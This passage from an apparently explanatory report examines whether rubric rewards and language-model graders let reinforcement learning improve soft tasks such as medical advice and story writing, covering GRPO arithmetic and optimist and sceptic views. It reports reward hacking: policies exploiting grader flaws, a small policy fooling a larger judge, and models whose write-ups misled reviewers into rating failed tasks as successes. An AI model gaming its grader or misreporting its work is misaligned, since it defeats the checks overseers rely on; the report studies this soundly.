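# Whether rubric rewards and model graders can widen the range of tasks AI can be trained on

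## How rubrics and model graders turn a soft task into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and the training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use this method late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. It has improved these models most in mathematics and programming, where a program can mark an answer right or wrong.

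Much of what people want from a language model can't be marked by a program. A reply to a worried patient, a legal memo and a short story have no answer key, and the quality of each has several parts, some of which are matters of judgement. This report calls these soft tasks, to distinguish them from checkable tasks, which a program can mark. Since 2025 researchers have tried to use reinforcement learning on soft tasks by having a second language model mark the answers, often against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one question or one kind of question.

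A model grader can assign a reward to any task, so having a reward is little evidence that a task is trainable. In this report, a task is trainable if reinforcement learning on it improves the actual quality of the answers and not only the reward. Because of how training works, the reward can rise without the answers getting better.

### From several answers to one update

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a question, it writes several answers, which differ because the policy picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. A grader scores every answer. The training program then slightly adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens of the higher-scoring answers more probable in that context and the tokens of the lower-scoring ones less probable. It repeats this with new questions.

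"Better" needs a yardstick. Most of the rubric experiments use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method trains a separate network to estimate how well the policy should do on a question. GRPO drops that network and compares the answers with one another. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

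A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

An answer that scores above the average gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely, while one that scores below it becomes less likely. When the reward covers only the finished answer, every token in the answer gets the same advantage, so the method cannot credit the specific sentences that raised the score. To keep the policy from changing too sharply, the method caps how much credit one update can get for shifting a token's probability and penalizes drift from an earlier copy of the model.

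Training produces many answers to grade. In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek sampled 64 per question. For the first reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million answers. People could not plausibly mark them all, so the grading has to be automated.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that the policy nearly always or nearly never gets right, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Suppose a program marks 16 answers right or wrong. If eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1. If only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9. If all 16 get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric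 Rewards* (2026) draws the lesson that a rubric reward should differ whenever answers differ in quality, and should keep partial credit instead of reducing it to pass or fail.

GRPO can also amplify noise in the grader's scores. If a slightly erratic grader gives four equally good answers 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A meaningless difference of a hundredth of a point then pushes the policy as hard as a real difference would. But a grader that is too generous to every answer by the same amount does no harm, because subtracting the mean removes the excess. GRPO therefore depends on the grader soundly comparing a handful of answers by the same model to the same question.

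### Why mathematics and code came first

In mathematics and code, the comparison takes almost no effort. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier work had scored answers with a reward model, trained on human comparisons to predict which answer people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a function that gave 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and none otherwise. Its roughly 30,000 training prompts covered school and competition mathematics and instructions whose constraints a program can check. (It used an older algorithm than GRPO, but the term RLVR describes where the reward comes from, whichever algorithm is used.) Its 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

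DeepSeek achieved much larger gains with the same idea. Its policy had to put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in this reasoning training because it had observed that they are prone to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without doing the task better.

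What makes a task suit this treatment? The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Solutions to one problem can be ranked by how good they are, beyond pass or fail.

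Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The law is loose because nobody has measured verifiability on a scale that could show proportionality, but his list of conditions is useful. Mathematics with an answer key meets the first four. It fails the fifth, a graded signal, on any single answer, but Wei replies that averaging over many examples recovers one.

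A model grader marks answers quickly, many copies can run at once, and with a rubric it can give partial credit, which an answer key cannot. The first and fourth conditions, that there is an agreed standard and that the marks follow it, are more doubtful. Outside medicine, there is some evidence that experts can agree on a standard. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark in finance and law, experts wrote weighted criteria for each question, and experts agreed on the validity of the criteria 93.9% of the time. This is weaker evidence that no important criteria are missing, because the agreement was only about the criteria listed.

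Wei's conditions also describe a check as it is before anyone trains against it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) adds that a usable verifier must be robust under optimization, as well as being sound and taking few resources to run. Robust here means that a generator trained against the verifier should not be able to earn reward systematically for false claims. According to the paper, model judges, reward models and human raters all fail this test under enough optimization pressure. Its supporting evidence is a 2023 experiment in which Gao and colleagues optimized against a fixed reward model. Applying that result to a grader that uses a rubric requires further argument.

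### When judging is easier than doing

The case for model graders relies on checking an answer being easier than producing one. Solving a Sudoku means trying many candidates, while checking a finished grid takes a moment. *RLSR* (2025) calls this the generator-verifier gap. If the gap is wide enough, a grader no more capable than the model being trained could still give it useful scores.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) gives a theoretical basis for this intuition. When solutions are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, slow to find, a compact checker exists even where a compact solver may not, and a simpler function should take fewer examples to learn. Checking can also be easier than solving because of how the problem was made. In one exercise from *RLVE* (2025), the policy must integrate a function that was produced by differentiating another. The checker has the original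 function, so it doesn't need to integrate anything. Tools can also give the checker an advantage, and *RLSR* proposes letting the judge run code that the policy cannot run.

None of this guarantees a gap on soft tasks, and Wei gives examples where checking takes as much work as doing the task, or more. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Results on factual questions are mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an evaluation that found no gap for one model on a set of everyday factual questions. Its own experiments found a gap, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts.

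A rubric can widen the gap between how hard a task is to do and how hard it is to check. Wei observes that work done in advance can make a hard check easy, as an answer key does for a competition problem. A doctor who writes down what a good reply must contain has done most of the medical thinking before grading starts. If the question is about a feverish baby, the grader only has to check whether the reply tells the parent to go to hospital, which is closer to reading comprehension than to deciding on treatment. The drawback is that a grader that keeps to the list will ignore any merits or faults the doctor left off it.

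### Three ways for a language model to grade

In the simplest set-up, the grader reads the question and the answer and returns a single holistic score, say from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this as a baseline, along with a version in which the grader also sees a reference answer. Holistic scoring takes little compute, but it is hard to audit because the grader gives no reasons for the score.

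In a comparison, the grader sees two answers and picks the better one. People often find this easier than giving an absolute score, but a language model's verdict can depend on which answer comes first. When DeepSeek built its comparison data for general helpfulness, it had a model judge each pair four times with the order shuffled, and kept only pairs with a clear average difference. A comparison also ranks answers without scoring them, so to get a reward, developers can count an answer's wins within the group or, like DeepSeek, train a reward model on the pairs.

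In the last set-up, the grader answers yes or no for each criterion in a rubric, and a formula combines the answers. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey this literature in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* and call such rubrics "atomic", meaning that the grader decides whether something is present, not how much of it there is. Gunjal and colleagues note that RLVR works the same way, since an answer key amounts to a rubric with a single criterion.

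The number of grader calls depends on the scoring method. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question, and their medical rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. With those numbers, holistic scoring takes 16 calls per question. Marking each criterion in a separate call takes about 120, as does comparing every pair of answers.

Splitting quality into separately marked items does not always improve grading. Chen and colleagues report a 2026 finding that, on tasks where completeness matters, a holistic grader with a detailed rubric did better than one that marked items singly, because item-by-item marking can miss what the answer as a whole leaves out. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having a grader read the rubric and give one overall score, which worked better than adding up item scores in their tests.

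### The rubric reward, worked through

The best-known rubric formula comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or misleading content. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets out, the score is the sum of the points for all criteria the answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive points only, with the result held between 0 and 1:

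R = (points of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points), limited to the range 0 to 1

HealthBench's scoring formula was made for evaluation, but *CLR-voyance* (2026) uses it directly as the GRPO reward for training a model that advises on hospital patients.

In an invented example, a parent writes that a three-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C. The rubric gives 5 points for telling the parent to seek emergency care now, 3 for naming the warning signs to watch for, and 2 for explaining how to take the temperature correctly, for a maximum of 10. It subtracts 4 points for suggesting aspirin, which can cause a rare but severe illness in children. The policy writes four answers, and the second meets every positive criterion but also suggests aspirin.

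| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage | Reward if the grader misses the aspirin | Advantage in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3 | 0.8 | 1.24 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 5, 3, 2, −4 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.41 | 0.3 | −0.57 |
| 4 | none | 0 | −1.40 | 0 | −1.33 |

With correct marking the rewards average 0.425 and their standard deviation is 0.303, so the first answer's advantage is 0.375 / 0.303, or 1.24. (This divides the squared deviations by the number of answers, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Conventions differ, as *OR Else* (2026) notes; dividing by one fewer would shrink all four advantages by the same factor and leave their order and signs alone.)

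If the grader overlooks the aspirin, the second answer's reward rises to the maximum of 1.0. Its advantage becomes 1.20, the largest of the four, so it is reinforced most strongly. Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so training reinforces the sentence about aspirin as strongly as the sentence about the emergency room. The first answer, which is sound, loses nearly half its advantage although it hasn't changed.

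Even in the correctly marked columns, the dangerous answer has a positive advantage of 0.58, so training makes it more likely, including the part about aspirin. This happens because its three good items outweigh the dangerous one and the rest of the group is mediocre. The penalty would have to reach −7 before this answer fell below the group's average. Rewording the criterion would not help. Gunjal and colleagues phrase such items positively ("avoids misinformation") and divide by the sum of all the weights. Here that changes every reward but leaves all four advantages unchanged, because GRPO subtracts the mean and rescales.

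When a reward sums its criteria, meeting the easy ones can make up for missing the one that matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this weakness compensation. It tested such a reward by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming one more concrete item, without analyzing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

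They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on such a reward. Its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, the kind of score training was meant to raise, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate physician-agreed criteria that training had not used, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model, not a clinician, graded both sets. But two graders from different model families compared pairs of medical answers without a rubric, and they also preferred the untrained model's answers, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. By the definition above, medical advice was not trainable with that reward, although the score that most published work reports would have shown a gain. The same method did much better on writing, where both graders preferred the trained model's answers almost every time.

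## The view that model graders will keep widening what can be trained

Optimists about model graders would blame the medical result above on one badly built reward. They see the grading of soft tasks as an engineering problem that gets easier with time. Their argument has four premises:

1. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one.
2. A rubric breaks a vague judgement into small ones that a language model makes well.
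3. Graders improve with each generation of models, and developers can give a grader more computing time, tools and reference material than the policy has.
4. A noisy grader still points training in the right direction on average.

If all four premises hold, developers can extend reinforcement learning to new soft tasks about as fast as someone can write down what good work looks like. Different people defend different premises. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) come closest to defending the whole argument in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They trained small models to write stories and answer health questions, using an untrained copy of the same model as the grader.

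### Recognizing good work

The second half of Wei's verifier's law is that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei expects AI to be much stronger on such tasks than on others, so the law alone gives little reason to expect progress on soft tasks. The optimists add that developers can make soft tasks easy enough to verify.

Motwani and colleagues claim that recognizing a compelling story is easier than writing one, "even for the same model". A writer has to search a huge space of possible stories for one that is good and new, while a judge only has to rank the stories it is given.

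They tested this by having a model write several stories for a prompt, compare them in pairs and choose the one with the most wins. If the chosen story is better than the model's average story, the model can recognize better work than it usually produces. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged the results. The chosen stories won more than half of their comparisons even when the model had only two to choose from, and they won more often as the number of attempts rose. A model with 8 billion parameters gained more from choosing than one with 4 billion. But the experiment used GPT-5.2's judgments as the measure of quality, so it shows only that small models partly agree with a large model about which stories are better. They could agree because they all favor the same clichés.

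In *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect proposes using hindsight judgments to train agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Brown argues that a developer may be able to look back at an agent's work and tell good from bad without being able to write a complete scoring rule in advance. The grader can also use information that the policy didn't have when it acted, such as how a decision turned out.

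### Splitting one judgement into many

If RLVR is just a rubric with one criterion, as Gunjal and colleagues hold, tasks range from those with one criterion that a program can test to those with a dozen that take some reading to judge, with no sharp border between checkable and soft tasks. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on an interview discussed below, similarly claims that the class of verifiable things is larger than it seems once one counts the parts of each task. But Gunjal and colleagues show only that the two rewards share a formula, which is the same whether the yes-or-no marks come from a reliable program or from a model that misreads one answer in ten.

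The better evidence for this view comes from a test of the graders themselves. Graders of several sizes scored pairs of medical answers, one approved by practitioners and the other an altered version of it. Graders of every size scored the approved answer higher more often when they had a rubric, and the small graders improved most. The test may overstate the benefit of rubrics, since a rubric makes it easy to catch an edit that removes something on its list. But training gave a similar result. The weakest policy trained with a rubric scored 0.250, almost as high as the best policy trained without one, at 0.254. In that experiment, adding a rubric raised the score about as much as switching from the worst grader to the best.

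Motwani and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for judging one criterion at a time. Suppose a grader compares two stories on overall merit, giving 13 criteria equal weight. Its verdict is weak evidence of which story is more original, because the other 12 criteria can easily outweigh originality. In a standard model of noisy comparisons, the information about one criterion is proportional to the square of its weight when the comparisons are close. The overall verdict then carries only 1/169 as much information about originality as a verdict on originality alone.

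That figure overstates the benefit if the goal is a better story overall. On the same assumptions, 13 overall verdicts give as much information about total merit as one verdict on each of the 13 criteria, and both take the same number of grader calls. So splitting the judgement helps only if the grader is more accurate on narrow questions than on broad ones, or if training concentrates on a few criteria at a time, as the method of Motwani and colleagues does. In the grader test by Gunjal and colleagues, the graders read the whole rubric and then gave one score, so the test doesn't settle whether graders are more accurate on narrow questions. It does support the more modest claim that graders do better when given written criteria.

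### Better graders, or better-prepared ones

Developers can use each new model as a grader, so optimists expect grading to improve along with models' other abilities. Chen and colleagues expect rubrics to remain the "enduring bridge between human intentions and machine behavior" as models become more capable, although their survey also has a chapter on how rubrics fail.

A grader's inputs may matter more than its size. Gunjal and colleagues had several models write rubrics, trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on each set of rubrics, and tested it on 1,000 held-out HealthBench questions.

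| Who wrote the rubrics | Reference answers available to the writer | Policy's HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | no | 31.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | no | 31.1% |
| Qwen, 72 billion parameters | no | 32.7% |
| GPT-4o | no | 34.2% |
| o3-mini | no | 32.4% |
| o3-mini | yes | 35.9% |
| People | not applicable | 34.8% |

Making the Qwen rubric writer ten times larger added 0.8 points, while giving o3-mini the reference answers added 3.5. These differences are small, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both during training and in the final test, so any bias in its grading could have affected both what the model learned and how it scored. Still, the results cast some doubt on the hope that graders will improve without extra work. The largest gain came from reference answers that someone had to supply for each question, and that work would still be needed with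 a stronger model.

Optimists can reply that stronger models will eventually write the reference answers too. They can also argue that developers can give more tools and computing time to the grader alone. Motwani and colleagues suggest that using more computing power for verification might make training more robust, but they leave this to future work.

### Why a noisy grader may be enough

A grader doesn't have to be right every time to be useful. Suppose the policy writes two answers and the grader picks one. Motwani and colleagues prove that the expected gain in quality over a single answer is

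gain = (average difference in quality between the two answers) × (grader's skill)

Skill here is the chance that the grader picks the better of two answers, minus one half, with pairs weighted by how much they differ in quality. Suppose that two answers differ by 0.2 on average, on a quality scale from 0 to 1, and that the grader picks the better one 60% of the time, regardless of the gap. Its skill is 0.1, so following its choices raises average quality by 0.02 compared with choosing at random. A perfect grader would raise it by 0.1.

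Motwani and colleagues then show that a small training step towards the answers that win more comparisons raises expected quality in proportion to this gain. A grader that is right 60% of the time therefore improves the policy about a fifth as fast as a perfect one, but in the same direction. This is the most precise version of the optimists' claim about noise. The proof assumes very small steps and a grader whose verdict doesn't depend on which answer it reads first. They present it as an account of the mechanism, not as a guarantee about GRPO in practice.

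The weighting by size matters. A grader that judges ten pairs might be right about eight whose answers differ by 0.1 and wrong about two whose answers differ by 0.5. It would be 80% accurate, but following its choices would lower quality by an average of 0.01 per pair. The missed aspirin in the earlier example is an error of this kind. Random mistakes average out over many comparisons, but rare, serious and consistent ones do not.

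### Staying accurate while the policy changes

All of this can be true when training starts and stop being true later. The proof requires the grader to have positive skill on the answers that the *current* policy writes, and every training step changes the policy. Motwani and colleagues describe three ways in which the gain can disappear. The policy's answers may all become equally good or bad. The answers may still differ in quality, but the grader can't tell them apart. Or reward hacking may turn the grader's skill negative, so that further training makes the answers worse.

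So the optimists need to show that a grader stays accurate on answers that training has favoured because the grader scored them highly. This is a stronger claim than that judging is easier than doing. Testing a grader on an untrained model's answers, as in the experiment with chosen stories, provides evidence that judging is easier, but little evidence that the grader stays accurate once a model is trained against it.

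When Motwani and colleagues trained on a fixed rubric, the reward kept climbing while the quality of the stories did not consistently improve. Their method keeps the same grader but adds a new criterion every 100 steps of story training, before the policy has learned to exploit the old ones. This is a more defensible reason for optimism than trusting a fixed grader, because developers only need to change the criteria faster than the policy can exploit them. The method also needs a supply of new criteria. Motwani and colleagues specified the 13 in their story rubric by hand, and they list automatic discovery of criteria as future work.

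### Claims from OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-known claim of progress on soft tasks concerns mathematics. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where school students write full proofs. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who credited new techniques that make language models "a lot better at hard-to-verify tasks". Brown pointed out that experts need hours to grade such proofs, whereas each answer on the AIME, another mathematics contest, is a whole number from 0 to 999.

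In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, his colleague Alexander Wei (not the Wei of the verifier's law) said the early sign that excited the team was improvement on hard-to-verify tasks. Another member, Sheryl Hsu, hoped to apply the techniques to other kinds of reasoning. The team did not explain the techniques, so it isn't clear from the interview whether a model grader was responsible. Proofs are also an unusually favourable case because, although they are slow to check, mathematicians agree on what makes one correct, while readers have no such agreement about what makes a short story good. Three former medalists graded each proof and were unanimous on whether it was correct.

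Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was confident about soft tasks for a different reason. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he was "almost certain" of a reliable path to tasks such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars, though he said any fundamental uncertainty he had was about tasks like these. He was confident because models trained on tasks that can be verified already get substantially better at tasks that can't.

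Amodei's argument could be right even if model graders fail. A model might improve at writing because of its training in mathematics and code, which makes the optimists' view harder to test. Showing that the graders caused the improvement would require comparing a model trained with them against a similar model that got the same amount of training on checkable tasks alone.

### What the view predicts

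If the optimists are right, people who had no part in the training should prefer the trained model's answers on soft tasks, and more strongly as models get larger. On one rival view, unreliable graders are the limit, so independently judged gains should fade or reverse as training continues, and more capable models may find the graders' weaknesses sooner. On another, soft tasks must first be made checkable, so gains should depend on how much of each task a reliable check covers, and a larger grader should not make up for a missing check.

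Motwani and colleagues have some evidence for both of the optimists' predictions, but from different tests. The test with independent human judges covered only one model size. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred those by the trained 4-billion-parameter model 70.5% of the time. The comparison across model sizes used a language model as the judge, and trained Qwen models beat their own untrained versions 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion.

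Size can't be the whole explanation either, because a Llama model, from another family, scored 76.4% with only 3 billion parameters. Even 14 billion parameters is small, so the trend is little evidence about the largest models. A stronger test would have people compare trained and untrained models at several sizes and at several points in a long training run, with the grader scaled up alongside the policy.

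## The view that training will stall where graders become unreliable

Sceptics can accept most of the optimists' premises but doubt that a grader stays accurate while a policy trains against it. Some answers score well because they are good and others because the grader is wrong about them, and training reinforces both in the same way.

Sceptics therefore expect the reward to keep rising after the answers have stopped getting better. They disagree about how much real improvement comes first.

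### How training finds a grader's mistakes

Even a rare grading mistake can matter. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has an odd feature that makes the grader wrongly give it full marks. A developer who tests the grader on 1,000 sample answers has a 90% chance of missing the problem. But at the 512 answers per training step that DeepSeek used for its first reasoning model, the feature should turn up about five times in the first 100 steps.

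If the other 15 answers in the group all get the same lower score, GRPO reinforces the lucky answer as strongly as it would reinforce a single correct answer. The policy then produces the feature slightly more often, so training reinforces it again. If this continues, every answer eventually has the feature and gets full marks, so the policy learns nothing more from the question.

In this example the policy finds the mistake only by chance, but a more capable policy may find mistakes sooner. Rogero (2026) concludes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, that more capable models hack rewards in more sophisticated ways. If this is also true when a model grader gives the reward, developers will have to improve the grader just to keep it as reliable as it was against the previous policy.

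A rubric makes it harder for a bad reply to score well, but it can't catch every error. The rubric for the feverish baby subtracts points for aspirin because its author thought of that mistake. A reply could also give the wrong dose of a safe medicine, invent an emergency number, or recommend the hospital and then play down the fever. The author can list the few things a good reply must contain, but not every way it could go wrong. Adding a catch-all criterion such as "contains nothing harmful" would require the grader to make the broad judgement that the rubric was meant to break up.

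The grader's knowledge also limits training. If the grader can't tell which of two drug doses is correct, its scores may still differ a little because one answer sounds more confident or cites a guideline. GRPO rescales scores so that small differences count as much as large ones, so the policy learns to sound confident and cite guidelines, whether or not the dose is right. When the grader can't judge correctness, the reward measures only how persuasive an answer is. Optimists reply that a grader can judge work that the policy can't yet produce. Sceptics can accept this and still argue that it only delays the point at which the policy's answers become too advanced for the grader to judge.

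### Karpathy's account

The best-known example comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he described training a model on mathematics problems with a language model grading the solutions. Training seemed to go well until the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The researchers read the solutions and found that the grader was giving full marks to ones that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh".

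Karpathy said the grader's verdict was unreliable because no such string had appeared in its training data. Researchers call an input like this an adversarial example. Developers can add the string to the grader's training data with a score of zero, but Karpathy said the new grader would still have "an infinity of adversarial examples". He thought training against a model grader might work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

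This is a recollection, and he didn't say how large the grader was or how long the training ran. His limit of 10 or 20 steps also looks too low, since Motwani and colleagues trained their story-writing model for 100 steps between changes to the criteria, and human annotators preferred the result. But his example may understate the danger on soft tasks, because a confident, mistaken medical answer is much harder to spot than "dhdhdhdh".

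Karpathy also conceded that adversarial examples would probably become harder to find after a few rounds of repair, though he wasn't sure. This weakens his argument considerably, because a grader with infinitely many flaws can still be useful if the policy almost never writes an answer that triggers one.

Karpathy has changed his views on AI quickly before. The podcaster Rob Wiblin notes that he called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his position two months later, though that reversal was about agents, not graders. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted in April, Karpathy still contrasted code, where unit tests give a clear reward, with writing, which is "much harder to explicitly judge". He also said coding has progressed rapidly because it is worth more to business customers and so gets more of the developers' attention. If that is part of the explanation, slow progress on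 writing is weaker evidence that graders are the obstacle.

### Doubts about the Olympiad result

In July 2025, OpenAI claimed to have made models better at hard-to-verify tasks. In *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, a discussion of the announcement on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI, the first commenter objected that mathematical proofs are a poor example of such tasks. The commenter wanted to see results in a domain that really is hard to verify, or a convincing technical argument that the method would generalize.

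Proofs are slow to grade by hand, but mathematicians can in principle translate one into a formal language and have a program check it. That gives a grader a definite standard to learn. The commenter added that the model's proofs were poorly written, and that writing is the part of the task that is hard to verify. The writing may have been poor only because OpenAI didn't reward good writing.

Press reports later suggested that OpenAI had one language model grade another's answers, giving the grader extra computing power and sources to consult. One writer on LessWrong found this underwhelming, because "use the LLM as a judge" was hardly a breakthrough. The reports left the technical details unclear, and a familiar idea might still work much better with more resources. But if the reports were right, the sceptics' doubts about model graders apply to OpenAI's method too.

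Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gives another reason for caution in *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO*. It argues that the problems the model solved were easy to medium by the contest's standards, and that earlier systems were already close to solving such problems. If so, the medal mainly showed better reliability, and it is little evidence for a new technique and even less evidence that the technique would work on soft tasks.

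### Sceptical statements from 2026

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar case in the Redwood Research essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), based on his experience using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. He thinks AI systems are getting better at making their work look good faster than at doing it, especially where the work is hard to check.

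He often had a second copy of the model review the work. This helped, but the first copy's write-up sometimes misled the reviewer into rating a failed task as a success, occasionally even when he had told it to look for that exact kind of cheating. The reviewers' ratings could be a surprisingly poor measure of real progress, partly because runs that cheated got less done but looked better.

Reviewers also seemed to judge less well when the system doing the project had used its own periodic reviews to decide what to work on. Greenblatt presumes the work had become tuned to those reviews in a way that also misled a somewhat different review process. If he is right, the problem can appear without further training, and a second model may be a less independent check than it seems.

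Greenblatt mainly blames the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. He infers this from the models' behavior, and says it is often unclear whether a failure comes from bad incentives or lack of ability. His projects were also harder to check than most people's. In a footnote, he guesses that more training on hard-to-check tasks improves performance on balance but makes the models' behavior more adversarial.

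He gives about a 70% chance that within a year the problems he describes will be much smaller on tasks that are as hard for the models of that time as today's tasks are for today's models. But he thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and where checking the work may not be much easier than doing it.

Ruthenis is more pessimistic in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a 2026 LessWrong post, arguing that RLVR "only works in domains with easily verifiable rewards" and that the abilities it produces don't carry over to other domains. The first claim is close to true by definition, but the second contradicts Amodei's reason for confidence about soft tasks. If these abilities don't carry over and model graders also fail, reinforcement learning has no obvious way to improve performance on soft tasks.

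Ruthenis's main evidence is that AI systems' mathematical results have been "conceptually stale". He counts OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, among these because he thinks it laboriously combines known methods and introduces no new ideas. One respondent objects that the project required keeping thousands of agents on track, which looks like the kind of long-term strategic skill that Ruthenis doubts this training can produce. Either way, his argument is about training with checkable rewards, so it provides little evidence about how well model graders work.

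### A strong and a weak version

In the strong version of the sceptics' view, reinforcement learning with model graders can't make lasting improvements on soft tasks, because training leads the policy to exploit the grader's flaws first. In the weak version, real gains come early and then level off near the limit of the grader's competence. Karpathy is close to the strong version, though he allows for a few steps of progress, while Greenblatt's footnote fits the weak one.

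| Stage or change | Strong version predicts | Weak version predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | Reward rises, but independent judges see little or no gain | Reward and independently judged quality both rise |
| Later, with the same grader | Reward rises while quality stays flat or falls | Reward rises while quality stays flat or falls |
| After a switch to a better grader | Reward hacking may come later, but there is still no lasting gain | Quality reaches a higher ceiling |

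Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a controlled experiment that is relevant to both versions of this view. The design follows the 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the reference grader and treated its scores as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores, then used these models as graders to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The reference grader then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

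The first experiments used training graders that gave a score without reasoning about it. Most policies eventually earned the maximum reward from these graders, but their scores from the reference grader peaked and then fell. This happened with every size of training grader, though larger ones delayed the fall and generally produced a higher peak. The results fit the weak version well, since changing the grader moved the ceiling but didn't remove it.

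Rubrics didn't prevent the fall either. The reference grader wrote a separate rubric for each prompt, and these rubrics raised the 14-billion-parameter grader's agreement with the reference grader from 88 to 90, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The policies still learned to exploit the 14-billion-parameter grader. A developer who had checked only the agreement between the two graders before training would have had little warning of this.

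This time the training graders learned from examples of the reference grader's reasoning and then reasoned before scoring, and the reference grader's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But when Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of one policy's answers, they found that it had learned to fool the reference grader as well. The same policy, which had 8 billion parameters, also beat the baseline model about 90% of the time in creative writing on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

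A policy trained against a 4-billion-parameter grader fooled a reference grader with about 120 billion parameters. This is a problem for the weak version of the view as well as for the optimists. If the grader's competence sets the ceiling, a much stronger model should be able to detect when a small policy has stopped improving. How hard a grader is to fool may therefore matter more than its knowledge. The result also makes approval from a second language model, including the GPT-5.2 judgments behind some of the optimists' results, weaker evidence that quality has improved, so people need to read the answers too.

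The experiment used small policies and kept each training grader fixed. A developer who read the answers during training could stop it or repair the grader, so the results don't show that training has to end this way.

The strong version looks wrong as a general claim, because human annotators preferred the stories from the model that Motwani and colleagues trained. The weak version is consistent with that result, since they kept adding criteria during training. But if every new criterion counts as a new grader, no success could count against the weak version. To make it testable, its proponents have to specify in advance what counts as a change of grader and how long an unchanged grader should keep producing real gains. Their remaining disagreement with the optimists is then largely about whether finding and repairing a grader's flaws takes too much time and money for training to continue.

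## The view that soft tasks must first be made checkable

Optimists and sceptics disagree about how long a grader can stay accurate while a policy trains against it. A third group thinks developers should avoid training against model graders, because a language model's opinion of an answer is a poor reward however good the model is. They argue that reinforcement learning can be extended to a new task only when something outside the model can determine whether an answer is right. Most of the work is then redesigning the task so that its answers can be checked that way.

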